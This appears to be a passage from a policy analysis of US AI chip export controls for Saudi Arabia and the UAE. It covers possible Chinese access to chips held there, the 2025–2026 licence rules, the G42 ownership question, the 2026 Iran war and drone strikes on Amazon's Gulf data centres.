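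In 2024 the Financial Times reported that Prosperity7, a Saudi Aramco venture fund, had joined a funding round of about $400 million for Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer of large language models. The US put Zhipu on a trade blacklist in January 2025. It is unclear whether Prosperity7 still holds its shares. If it does, Aramco has a stake in Zhipu as well as in Humain, where it has been a shareholder since November 2026.

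The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Aramco had also installed DeepSeek, a Chinese model, in its main data centre, though the company may have changed models since. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, which reduces the risk because Aramco can run a copy on its own machines without sending data to China. The copy could still contain hidden flaws, but it gives DeepSeek no access to Aramco's chips.

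The Saudi government is open about this. Alswaha was speaking in Hong Kong, where he presented Saudi Arabia as a link between East and West and welcomed Eastern technology companies that had begun investing in the kingdom. Saudi trade with China rose from $42 billion in 2016 to $107.5 billion in 2024, according to Zawya.

### How a Chinese user could benefit without moving a chip

The Chinese cloud companies have their own facilities and customers, and their presence alone does not give anyone in China access to American chips. But a Chinese company could benefit from American chips that stay in Saudi Arabia in at least four ways. No public evidence shows that any of these has happened at Humain.

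A Chinese company could rent American chips by opening an account with a Saudi cloud provider, then upload its data and code, train a model and download the result. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner proposes checking each chip's location by having it communicate with a "landmark" computer. A quick reply would prove that the chip is nearby, because signals cannot travel faster than light. This would help to catch smugglers, but it would not detect remote use by a Chinese customer, because the rented chips would still be in their approved location.

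Customer records, payments and the pattern of use would all reveal a direct rental. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million hours of chip time. The first 6,000 chips from Humain's October 2026 order could supply that in 19 days, and they are faster than the chips DeepSeek used. No operator could overlook a job of that size, but smaller jobs, such as using a finished model to answer questions, would be much easier to miss.

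The risk is greatest where Humain sells to many customers. The National reported that, apart from the block set aside for one American client, the October order will go to Humain Cloud, which is to serve customers including AI companies, government bodies and businesses. Humain also wants foreign customers. *Trump's AI thaw*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, notes that the infrastructure Humain plans with AMD and Cisco is meant for global markets.

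The Chinese user can hire or set up an intermediary company in a third country, which rents the chips and passes on the results. The cloud provider may also be renting from someone else. The Neom campus that Humain is developing with DataVolt shows how long this chain can get, though nothing suggests that the companies there intend to serve restricted users. Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement to take up to 50 of the first 100 MW from late 2027, according to EnterpriseAM. As a cloud company, it would sell that computing to its own customers, and DataVolt might know very little about them even if it knew Nebius well.

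To identify a disguised user, an inspector would have to find out who owns the renting company, who pays its bills, where its staff log in from and where the finished model goes. A new company with no products of its own that suddenly rents thousands of chips would deserve a closer look. But these checks work only if every reseller in the chain keeps these records and has agreed to hand them over.

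**Shared contractors.** Some of the outside companies that install servers, update software and repair faults need administrator passwords. A contractor that also worked for a Chinese company could use its access to run unauthorised jobs, open an account for someone else or copy a model's weights. An attacker who broke into the contractor's systems could do the same without its knowledge.

Saudi companies that work with Chinese cloud providers could also have access to American systems. In November 2026 Tencent Cloud agreed to host computing capacity for OmniOps, a Saudi company whose software runs AI models for business customers (Tencent Cloud, 2026). If OmniOps also worked on American chips elsewhere in the kingdom, the same staff and tools would have access to both systems. That would be a reason to keep the accounts for the two systems separate, though it would not prove a leak.

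Login records would expose some misuse if the contractor could not alter them. Another check is to compare the work customers paid for with the electricity the chips used. Chips that draw full power while the billing system shows them as idle are probably running work that no one was billed for.

Customers of American-built data centres in Saudi Arabia may connect through the same carriers that serve Huawei's cloud region. As in the UAE, encryption would protect the contents of the traffic, but someone who secretly controlled a carrier's equipment could still see how much data was moving and between which addresses. To use the chips, the intruder would also need stolen passwords or a way into the internal network staff use to manage the servers.

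Stolen weights would be more valuable to a Chinese developer than a few hours of computing. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours, and a transfer that large should set off an alarm. A thief could instead spread the transfer over a month at about 3 megabits per second, less than a typical high-definition video stream. Detecting that would require strict limits on which outside addresses the machines can contact.

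### Whether promises are enough

Elizabeth Dent (2026), in *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test*, argues that promises like Amin's cannot settle the matter. Dent studies US policy towards the Gulf at the Washington Institute for Near East Policy. Foreign Policy published her article in November 2026, days after the Commerce Department extended its controls to some forms of remote access. She calls the new rule "a major step forward but not a complete solution", because someone still has to check who is using the chips. She thinks G42 should be judged on whether outsiders can verify its operations, ownership and partnerships. She says Saudi Arabia presents a similar challenge, and that its case gets harder to make as it keeps signing deals with both American and Chinese companies.

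Supporters of the chip sales worry more about what would happen if Washington refused to sell. The Middle East Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that the Gulf states could still pursue their AI ambitions without the US, though the path would be longer, more complex and involve Beijing. In a separate article, the institute warns that turning willing partners away would create an opening for China. On this view, each American system sold to Riyadh takes the place of a Chinese one that Washington could not monitor at all. The American Security Project adds that the US lost influence over the region's AI to China through earlier export controls, and that Chinese systems in the Gulf could help Beijing conduct surveillance there.

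Humain fits this argument well. Most of its partners are American, including Google, Adobe and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, according to an earlier Washington Institute article. American customers have also started to arrive. Luma AI, a Californian company that makes video models, planned to move some of its work to chips in Saudi Arabia in early 2026, according to Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*. But Humain had just led a $900 million investment round in Luma, so this is weak evidence that independent customers prefer Saudi Arabia.

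Outside Humain, American supply has not pushed Chinese companies out of the Saudi market. In the year after Washington approved chip sales to Humain, Tencent won its top licence and expanded, Huawei signed with Elm, and ByteDance chose Saudi Arabia for its first physical cloud in the region. Chinese companies might have grown even faster if the US had refused to sell. That is plausible for training large models, where Nvidia has no equal, but less plausible for ordinary business computing, which doesn't need the best chips.

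Even where American chips do displace Chinese ones, Dent's objection remains, because the four routes concern who can use the chips rather than who made them. A Chinese developer with access to a Saudi data centre would find it more useful if it were full of Nvidia chips than if it were full of Huawei's.

Washington could instead ask for a wider break with China. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* suggests using access to chips to make Gulf partners cut their operations with Chinese companies. The Washington Examiner article proposes requiring large buyers to give up all financial and ownership ties to China. If that condition also applied to Humain's owners, it could cover Aramco's Chinese investments, and Riyadh would then have to give up far more than it would by refusing Huawei's servers. Inspections and customer records would demand less of the kingdom because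 it would not have to expel anyone, but it would have to let a foreign government examine an industry it wants to control itself.

American companies may also become less willing to build there. In November 2026 Donald Trump threatened to tax those that build data centres overseas, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity for the Gulf* (2026). If American companies pulled back, Chinese providers already licensed in Riyadh could compete for their ordinary cloud business. The more Saudi companies move their systems to Tencent or BytePlus, as TruKKer is doing, the more disruptive it would be for Riyadh to expel Chinese providers if Washington demanded it in a confrontation.

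## American chip licences and their conditions, 2023 to 2026

Washington can make such demands because it controls the supply of the best AI chips. Its main tool is the export licence, which the Commerce Department can make conditional or withdraw. The US has changed the terms repeatedly since 2023, beginning with a licence requirement meant to keep chips out of China. By 2026 access also depended on investment, help in wartime and perhaps the nationality of G42.

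### From country lists to a deal between governments

The Commerce Department first restricted China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022. It tightened the controls a year later through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and a companion rule on chip-making equipment. To stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through middlemen, the department extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). It selected them using three country lists that it already kept for other purposes. Exports to the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar needed a licence because those countries were on one of the lists, Country Group D:4, which reflects concerns about missile technology.

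In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Close American allies had almost unlimited access to chips, and arms-embargoed countries had none. The UAE was in the middle tier, where the rule capped each country's total imports of computing power. A company there could avoid the cap by earning a special certification, which allowed it more than six times the computing power otherwise allowed for the entire country, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025). To qualify, the company had to re-examine its business with arms-embargoed countries, which include China.

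The rule never had this effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it, according to the American law firm Covington (2026). The department formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. Chip exports to the Gulf states still needed licences, because the 2023 requirement stayed in force.

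On the day the diffusion rule would have taken effect, Donald Trump was in Abu Dhabi to unveil the 5 GW campus. The project rests on a government-to-government agreement called the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The diffusion rule had set a cap on chips for the UAE, with published rules for exceeding it, but now the two governments would negotiate access. The UAE could hope to get far more chips through negotiation, but its access now depended on staying on good terms with one administration.

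### The approvals of November 2025

Six months later the department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. At the power per chip in Humain's October 2026 order, 35,000 chips would draw about 80 MW, two-fifths of Stargate UAE's first 200 MW.

Humain received the same allowance as G42 although it had publicly promised much less about China, so the allowances don't appear to have been set in proportion to what each company gave up. The Saudi and Emirati governments were also promising very large investments, and Washington may have wanted not to favour one Gulf partner over the other.

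The approvals came with American security conditions. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January 2026 that the company already had safeguards against chip diversion and unauthorised remote access, according to Ildenaro.it's *Tecnologia, per il campus di Abu Dhabi arrivano i chip di IA*, which relays a Bloomberg interview. He expected the first chips, mainly from Nvidia, Cerebras and AMD, to arrive within two months, and the campus to add 200 to 500 MW every quarter after the first 200 MW. In August workers were still fitting out the first two halls, so even with licences G42 could not expand as fast as it had hoped.

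### What the rule of July 2026 allows

On 10 July 2026, a new rule removed the UAE from the US export-control lists of countries that raise concerns about missiles and about chemical and biological weapons. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, also moved the country into Country Group A:5, which contains Washington's closest export-control partners. The Commerce Department gave several reasons, including Emirati investment in the US, the UAE's own export controls and its help in the Iran war.

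Exporters normally need no licence to send advanced chips to countries in Country Group A:5. The department made an exception by keeping the requirement for the UAE, then exempted a short list of recipients.

| Recipient in the UAE | Licence needed for advanced chips? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | State-owned companies, contractors and grantees do not qualify |
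| G42 and Core42, its cloud division | No, until 6 April 2027 | The exemption covers chips but not the other sensitive goods open to the rest of the list |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | No | No expiry date; subsidiaries qualify too |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund | Yes | The department "intends to favorably review" applications |
| Everyone else, such as the telecoms company du | Yes | May apply to join the list |

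The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list, so G42 would need a licence to import chips and install them for an unlisted Emirati company. The rule is less clear about G42's own subsidiaries. It generally extends the American companies' approval to their subsidiaries, but for G42 it names only G42 Cloud Technology and, separately, Core42. It doesn't mention Khazna, which is constructing the buildings for Stargate UAE. The omission matters little if Khazna only owns the buildings, but could become a problem if it also takes delivery of the chips.

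Emirati ministries and the armed forces have better terms than G42 because their exemption has no end date. A company applies to the Commerce Department to join the list. The commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The rule does not specify a role for the Defense Department, where some officials had doubts about G42.

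Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of Core42, one of the main beneficiaries, defended the change and disputed what he called inaccurate commentary (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, attacked the decision and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about possible national security risks (*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*, 2026). MGX had earlier used a cryptocurrency linked to the Trump family for a $2 billion investment.

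Saudi Arabia and Qatar got nothing comparable and remain subject to the older licence requirement, which applied to about 40 countries before November 2026, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Humain still needs a licence for its chips, and American companies need one to install their own in Saudi Arabia, including some that can send chips to Abu Dhabi without one.

The UAE's better terms are also easy to withdraw. The department issued the July rule without advance notice or public comment, under an exemption in export-control law, and put it into effect the day it became public. It could reverse the rule in the same way.

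### Must G42 become an American company?

The most disputed part of the July rule concerns what happens to G42 and Core42 on 6 April 2027, and the rule's introduction and binding text do not quite match on this point. In the introduction, the department says the two companies must apply again to keep their status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by that date. The binding text contains only a note that their authorisation expires automatically on 6 April unless the department gives notice otherwise, and does not mention becoming U.S. companies.

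Covington, following the rule's introduction, writes that the authorisations will expire unless the companies become American first. Steptoe (2026), following the note, mentions only the automatic expiry. The difference would matter if G42 became an American company in March 2027 and the department then did nothing. Under the introduction, G42 would keep its status without applying again, but under the note it would lose it. The note is the safer guide because it is part of the regulation itself, so G42 probably needs some action from the department even if it becomes American.

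The rule also does not define a "U.S. company". G42 might only have to incorporate in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority of its shares to American owners. EnterpriseAM raises a third possibility, that G42 would place its most sensitive operations under American control with a separate board. Export-control specialists told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a clause and did not know whether to take it seriously.

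EnterpriseAM offers three explanations of what Washington wants. Washington may be keeping its options open, rewarding the UAE now while setting a date to check for problems such as leaks to China. It may want something to trade in wider negotiations, including talks on Emirati investment. Or it may want a stake in G42, like those it has taken in other strategic companies such as Intel.

An expiry date alone would have served the first two purposes. The third explains why the department mentioned American nationality. But an administration that had decided to own part of G42 would probably have said what it wanted, and the vague wording fits a bargaining position better. Washington most likely wrote down an ambitious demand and left its content for later talks.

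G42 has at least explored the idea. In July 2026 it was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. EnterpriseAM notes that Bloomberg reported exploratory talks in September about selling a majority stake to an American company. G42 told EnterpriseAM that it already has American shareholders and partnerships, but declined to discuss the requirement. Its American shareholders include Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake.

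Full American ownership would make G42's chips more reliable from Washington's point of view, because American law would then apply to their owner as well as to the chips. It would also damage G42's business of selling "sovereign AI" to governments in the Middle East and Africa. G42 promises these governments legal and political control over their computing, but American investigators with a warrant can demand data that American companies hold abroad. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise the core pitch".

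If G42 simply reapplies, it should do so by early March 2027 to meet the 30-day limit. If its status lapses, under the note it will again need a licence for new chips, as it did in November 2025. The note does not require it to return or switch off the chips it already has.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until late 2026 the export controls dealt mainly with where chips went. A Chinese company could often rent restricted chips in a third country, though the Commerce Department had closed part of this gap. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier already needed a licence if a Chinese company was to be the main remote user of a data centre's capacity. A smaller Chinese tenant could fall outside this requirement.

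The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers these smaller tenants. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the site provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also counts Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries and any intermediary that trains a model for a Chinese company or supplies a model to it. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot safely avoid asking who will use the computing power.

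The limit is 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the department's measure of computing power. To find a chip's TPP, one multiplies the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operand, and takes the highest result across the formats the chip supports. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second:

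1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

TechCrunch's estimate, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats, is about 750. For the GB300, Nvidia advertises roughly 15,000 trillion four-bit operations per second for each graphics processor:

15,000 × 4 = 60,000 TPP per processor

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 processors

Nvidia sells these processors in racks of 72, so a Chinese customer would reach the limit with fewer than three racks. At the ratio of power to processors in Humain's October order, 200 processors would draw about half a megawatt. That is a very small part of a large Gulf data centre's capacity, and an operator could reach the limit with one medium-sized customer.

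A Chinese developer could stay just under the limit and still train a model like DeepSeek's V3, though it would fall behind rivals with larger clusters. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million hours of chip time to train V3, which would take about five months on 760 H100s. The developer might also rent a little computing power from each of several providers. Splitting one training run across them would not get around the limit, because the rule counts linked data centres together if they share work. Separate jobs at unconnected companies look harder to detect.

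### How the rule binds data centres already running

The November rule also covers chips that reached the Gulf years ago. If a data centre starts providing more than the permitted computing power to a Chinese company, the change of use counts as a new transfer and needs a licence, even if the current owner had no part in the original shipment. Data centres that were already providing such access have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. The department reviews applications case by case, so it can still permit some Chinese customers.

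Under the exemptions of July 2026, G42, Microsoft and the Emirati government can import American chips without a licence, but they still need one to serve a large Chinese customer with those chips. The department wrote in July that a place on the Emirati list does not override its controls on particular uses and users in part 744 of the export regulations, and the new control is in that part, as section 744.24. The November rule also kept the licence requirement for unlisted buyers in the UAE, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

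Exporters have to help with enforcement. They must get records showing how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control them, directly or indirectly. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping, according to National Law Review (2026). These requirements address the chains of resellers that could hide a Chinese customer from Humain or DataVolt, but they do less about misuse by staff or contractors without the operator's knowledge.

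Chinese companies are exempt from the limit on rented computing if they use it only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or videos to show people. An operator that relies on this exemption has to make sure the customer does not use the same chips to train a language model. Katten points out that the department's explanation of the rule seems to contradict the exemption, because it requires operators that serve such systems to get a licence after 90 days.

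Washington's main penalty for a foreign operator that breaks the rule is to refuse it future chips. The department can also put the company on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and has threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. These threats should work well on Humain, which has received only a small fraction of the computing it wants. An operator that had all the chips it needed, or expected no more, would have less to lose by taking a large Chinese customer. If Washington cut off a Gulf state's supplies early in a confrontation, it would lose much of its influence over how that state's companies used their existing chips.

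### What the Gulf states gave and what they hold

The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the US. Combs reported that Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who praised G42's tracking plans, cited the pledge when a House committee asked him about Emirati chip purchases. Saudi Arabia promised $600 billion in 2025, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman raised the figure to almost $1 trillion at the White House that November, a day before Washington approved Humain's chips. The timing suggests that investment and chips were negotiated together, though it does not show that one was a condition of the other.

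A country that has pledged to invest in the US has some leverage because it can slow the spending if relations sour. Once the money is in American companies, the advantage passes to the US government, which can freeze foreign assets on its territory. Shares in private companies are also hard to sell quickly. The July rule puts Emirati direct investment in the US at more than $1 trillion. If that figure is right, Abu Dhabi already has far more at risk in the US than the value of the chips it has bought.

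Emirati investors also own shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. MGX took part in earlier funding rounds at OpenAI and Anthropic. In October 2026 MGX and other Emirati funds were discussing investing up to $10 billion in OpenAI, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources (*OpenAI in US$30 billion round talks with UAE funds, BlackRock*, The Business Times, 2026). OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion and had postponed its stock market listing until at least 2027. An Emirati investment of $10 billion would make up a third of a $30 billion round but buy only about 0.7 per cent of the company.

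A holding that small would not let Abu Dhabi direct OpenAI's decisions. Abu Dhabi has influence because OpenAI needs the next investment. OpenAI would have reason to ask Washington to keep allowing chip exports to the UAE, because it is to operate Stargate UAE and Emirati funds help pay for its computing elsewhere. EnterpriseAM expects the White House to be careful too, because AI companies have been supporting the American stock market.

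These ties make a sudden break expensive for both countries, which favours continued supply in ordinary times. They are a weaker guide to what would happen in a confrontation with China, when Washington might accept large financial losses to keep computing power from a rival. The Emirati stakes in OpenAI give Abu Dhabi another reason to keep the company's machines running, but OpenAI has other data centres, so the shares would lose only part of their value if the Abu Dhabi site shut down.

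### What a withdrawn licence would stop

If the United States withdrew a licence, G42 or Humain could no longer legally import new chips and could expand only by installing those already in the country. Replacements for failed chips would also need permission, because they count as exports. The controls also cover some software and technical information for the chips, so some updates might stop.

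In May 2026, the department announced that it would enforce its licence requirement on Chinese companies' purchases outside China. It did not require data centres to stop using chips that these companies had already received, and it did not cut off servicing, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. The department could take a harder line with a Gulf state in a crisis, but stopping installed chips would require more than refusing to license new shipments.

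A data centre without spares would decline slowly. If 5 per cent of its chips failed each year, a cluster of 35,000 would still have about 30,000 after three years, and the operator could keep some of them going with parts from the broken ones. The data centre would become outdated much sooner. If computing capacity elsewhere tripled in a year during a takeoff, the capacity of a cluster that could not grow would fall by two-thirds relative to the rest, even if every chip still worked.

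Washington could switch off running machines only by ordering an American operator such as Oracle to stop, or by persuading the host government to shut them down. If G42 both owned and operated a cluster, Washington would have only the second option, unless G42 had become an American company by then.

The Emirati list allows Washington to punish one company and spare another. For example, Washington could let G42's exemption lapse in April 2027 while Microsoft and OpenAI continued to import chips. The effect on Stargate UAE would depend on who takes delivery of the chips and who counts as the end user. The campus could keep growing without G42's exemption if OpenAI or Oracle fills both roles, but new chips for OpenAI would need a licence again if G42 fills either one.

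## The Iran war of 2026

The Iran war has tested the Gulf states as hosts more directly than any dispute over licences. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, although Gulf governments had opposed a war. Iran retaliated against the Gulf states that host American forces, and in March its drones damaged three Amazon data centres. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar all kept their ties with Washington, but they differed greatly from one another in how they treated Iran.

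### The course of the war

The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and the Gulf states. It also shut down most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's energy supplies before the war, according to Business Standard's *Saudi, Turkey and Pakistan sign joint defence deal amid regional turmoil*. A ceasefire began on 8 April, but talks in Pakistan failed and the US Navy blockaded Iran. On 17 June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum to end the war. Washington lifted its blockade the next day and tankers sailed through the strait again, according to The Straits Times' *US-Iran deal takes effect, questions remain* (2026).

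The memorandum held, with interruptions, for three weeks. The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after Iran attacked merchant ships, and in the autumn the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, began attacking Saudi Arabia with missiles and drones. By 4 December the US was blockading Iranian ports again and had redirected at least 163 vessels, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. That day, Iran's top security official said the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait were not negotiable.

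### The UAE's airstrikes and its trade with Iran

Emirati officials first lobbied Washington not to start the war, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report from July. The Gulf states also refused at first to let anyone attack Iran from their territory. Iran attacked them anyway because they hosted American bases. It aimed nearly 3,000 missiles and drones at the UAE, more than at any other country in the region, according to DNA India's *UAE suspends all trade and financial ties with Iran until further notice* (2026).

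The Wall Street Journal reported in May that the UAE had joined the fighting, bombing a refinery on Iran's Lavan Island in early April, around the time Donald Trump announced the ceasefire. The attack started a large fire and knocked out a significant part of the refinery's capacity, according to Ynet's *UAE secretly struck Iran*. The UAE did not deny the report and pointed to its right to respond to hostile acts. It did not confirm the strikes, and Reuters could not verify them, according to Aaj News' *UAE carried out military strikes on Iran* (2026).

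By July the Journal was describing dozens of Emirati airstrikes, which the UAE had coordinated with the US and Israel. These accounts rely heavily on unnamed sources, but the Commerce Department gave them some support that month when it cited Emirati help in the war as a reason for easing limits on chip exports. H.A. Hellyer, a fellow at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, said in RUSI's *The U.A.E. Has Been Secretly Carrying Out Attacks on Iran* (2026) that the Emiratis had not wanted the war, but that after the first Iranian strikes they thought the regional picture had changed dramatically.

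An American official told the Journal that the UAE's decision to fight had shown the White House that it was a reliable ally. The decision does show that Abu Dhabi will take military risks alongside the US against a country that is attacking the UAE, but not that it would guard American chips well. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, said that help against Iran "doesn't necessarily mean they've demonstrated the capability to keep a data center secure."

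The UAE bombed Iran before it cut off all trade with the country. It stopped direct cargo shipping in early March but resumed it through Dubai's Jebel Ali port in late June, soon after the memorandum took effect. It halted all trade and financial transactions with Iran "until further notice" only on 18 August, according to PortNews' *UAE halts Iran trade and financial transactions after two ballistic missiles detected*.

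The announcement followed a missile alert. The UAE said it had detected two ballistic missiles from Iran, aimed at shipping, that fell into the sea. Iran denied launching them. Tankers belonging to ADNOC, the state oil company, had also been attacked repeatedly. The New Indian Express' *What's behind the UAE's decision to cut Iran trade ties?* (2026) points out that Washington was starting a new campaign against Iran's economy at the same time. The UAE may therefore have been helping the United States, its protector, as well as punishing Iran.

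Iran bought about $21 billion of goods from the UAE in 2024, nearly a third of its imports, and sold the UAE about $7 billion, according to PortNews. That $28 billion total is about a tenth of the GCC's trade with China. The UAE gave up this trade only after almost six months of war in which Iran fired at it. Part of the delay was due to the ceasefire, when there was some hope of peace. Even so, the UAE would probably hesitate longer before cutting off China, which buys and sells far more and has not attacked it.

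### Saudi Arabia's Makkah agreement

Saudi Arabia came under fire from Iran, the Houthis and Iranian-backed militias in Iraq. It too reportedly carried out secret strikes on launch sites inside Iran, but it kept more of its relationship with Tehran than the UAE did. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Oman sent official delegations to Khamenei's funeral in July, while the UAE, Kuwait and Bahrain did not, as Hellyer noted in *How the Iran War Forced the Gulf to Rethink Its Security* (2026).

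On 7 August, Saudi Arabia signed the Makkah Joint Defence Agreement with Turkey and Pakistan in Mecca. The three countries will treat an armed attack on any of them as an attack on all, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia, Turkiye and Pakistan sign Makkah joint defense agreement* (2026). They did not specify in their joint statement what each country would have to do in response, so Turkey, for example, could send troops or only issue a statement of support and still claim to have kept its commitment.

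Pakistan's commitment is easier to see because it has deployed about 8,000 troops to Saudi Arabia, along with fighter jets, drones and an air-defence system, according to Shafaq News' *Mecca Defense Agreement unites Saudi, Turkiye and Pakistan* (2026). Pakistan and Saudi Arabia had already signed a mutual defence pact in September 2025. The talks that brought in Turkey lasted nearly a year, so they must have begun before the war. The war probably made the agreement more urgent but did not prompt it.

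All three governments have avoided presenting the agreement as a break with Washington. A Turkish official said that it does not replace any existing one and that other countries in the region may join, according to CBS News' *Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Pakistan sign key defense agreement*. Rayed Krimly, a Saudi deputy minister, denied that the agreement creates a military axis or has any link to nuclear ambitions.

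The agreement looks like hedging in defence, but mostly among countries that already work with the US. Turkey belongs to NATO, and neither Turkey nor Pakistan could replace the American early-warning and missile-defence systems that protect Saudi Arabia. Pakistan, however, buys most of its weapons from China and would be very reluctant to side with Washington in a US-China conflict. The more Riyadh relies on Pakistani troops and air defences, the more reason it has to stay out of such a conflict too.

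### Qatar as host and mediator

Qatar hosts Al Udeid Air Base, the largest American base in the Middle East, and Iran attacked Qatar along with neighbouring states. Unlike the UAE, Qatar does not appear to have attacked Iran in return. It kept talking to Tehran and offered to host negotiations between the Americans and Iranians. The two sides agreed on 28 June to stop striking each other and were due to resume talks in Doha two days later, according to The Indian Express' *US and Iran 'stand down' on strikes* (2026).

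Qatari officials were also cautious about assigning blame. In the fighting just before the June truce, a Qatari citizen died of shrapnel wounds aboard a vessel that had gone missing. The interior ministry attributed the death to military operations in the area but gave no further details. The ministry may not have known who was responsible, but naming Iran would also have been awkward for a country about to host Iranian negotiators.

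Qatar was a useful mediator but not an indispensable one. Pakistan mediated the June memorandum, as Dincel reported in *UAE suspends all trade, financial activity with Iran 'until further notice'* (2026), and one round of talks took place in Switzerland. Mediating did not spare Qatar from Iranian pressure. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, warned in June that countries in the region must not let anyone use their territory or facilities for attacks on Iran. Qatar could not fully reassure Tehran while American forces remained at Al Udeid, and there is no public sign that it asked them to leave.

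If Qatar behaved the same way in a US-China confrontation, it would let American facilities keep operating while avoiding any public act against Beijing. That would suit a company that only wanted its data centre to stay open. It would be less helpful to Washington if American officials wanted Qatar to expel Chinese customers or share information about them, since a mediator has to remain acceptable to both sides.

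### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), divides each of its data-centre regions into "availability zones". Each zone has its own power, cooling and network, so that a region can keep working if it loses one, as Tom's Hardware's *Drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE and Bahrain* explains. In early March Iranian drones hit two AWS facilities in the UAE directly and damaged one in Bahrain by exploding nearby. The direct hits knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE.

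The attacks damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply. In some places, water from the fire-suppression systems caused more damage, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). The outages affected some banking operations, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

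Amazon's backup arrangements failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once, as Christian explained in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (2026). Separate zones work well against accidents. If two zones each fail independently on one day in a thousand, both will be down on only about one day in a million. That calculation doesn't apply when an attacker targets both zones, because the failures are no longer independent.

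At the end of April, 37 Amazon services in the UAE were still disrupted, and Amazon had suspended billing there and was urging customers to move to other regions, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*. The outage was worse in Bahrain, where the loss of a second zone in April took the whole cloud region offline.

On 15 September Amazon said it could not restore access to data and resources held only in its Bahrain region or only in one of its three zones in the UAE. It was still working on the other two zones and replacing damaged equipment. It promised the next update on Bahrain in early 2027, so that region may be out of service for at least eight months. Help Net Security reported that most customers had moved before the losses became permanent.

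EnterpriseAM reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had struck the Bahrain data centre because the site "played a key role in providing intelligence to the US military". The claim came days after Iran threatened American companies in the Gulf, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). Neither report contains evidence that the site provided intelligence. An enemy could make the same claim about many other data centres. Microsoft and Oracle also sell cloud services to the Pentagon, and Oracle is to help operate Stargate UAE.

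An AI developer could keep copies of its models in another country, which is fairly cheap and would spare it the worst loss Amazon's customers suffered. Replacing the computing power is much harder. A bank's website can run on spare machines in Europe, but a training run that uses 80,000 chips needs another cluster of about that size. In a takeoff, other developers would probably be using all the clusters that large.

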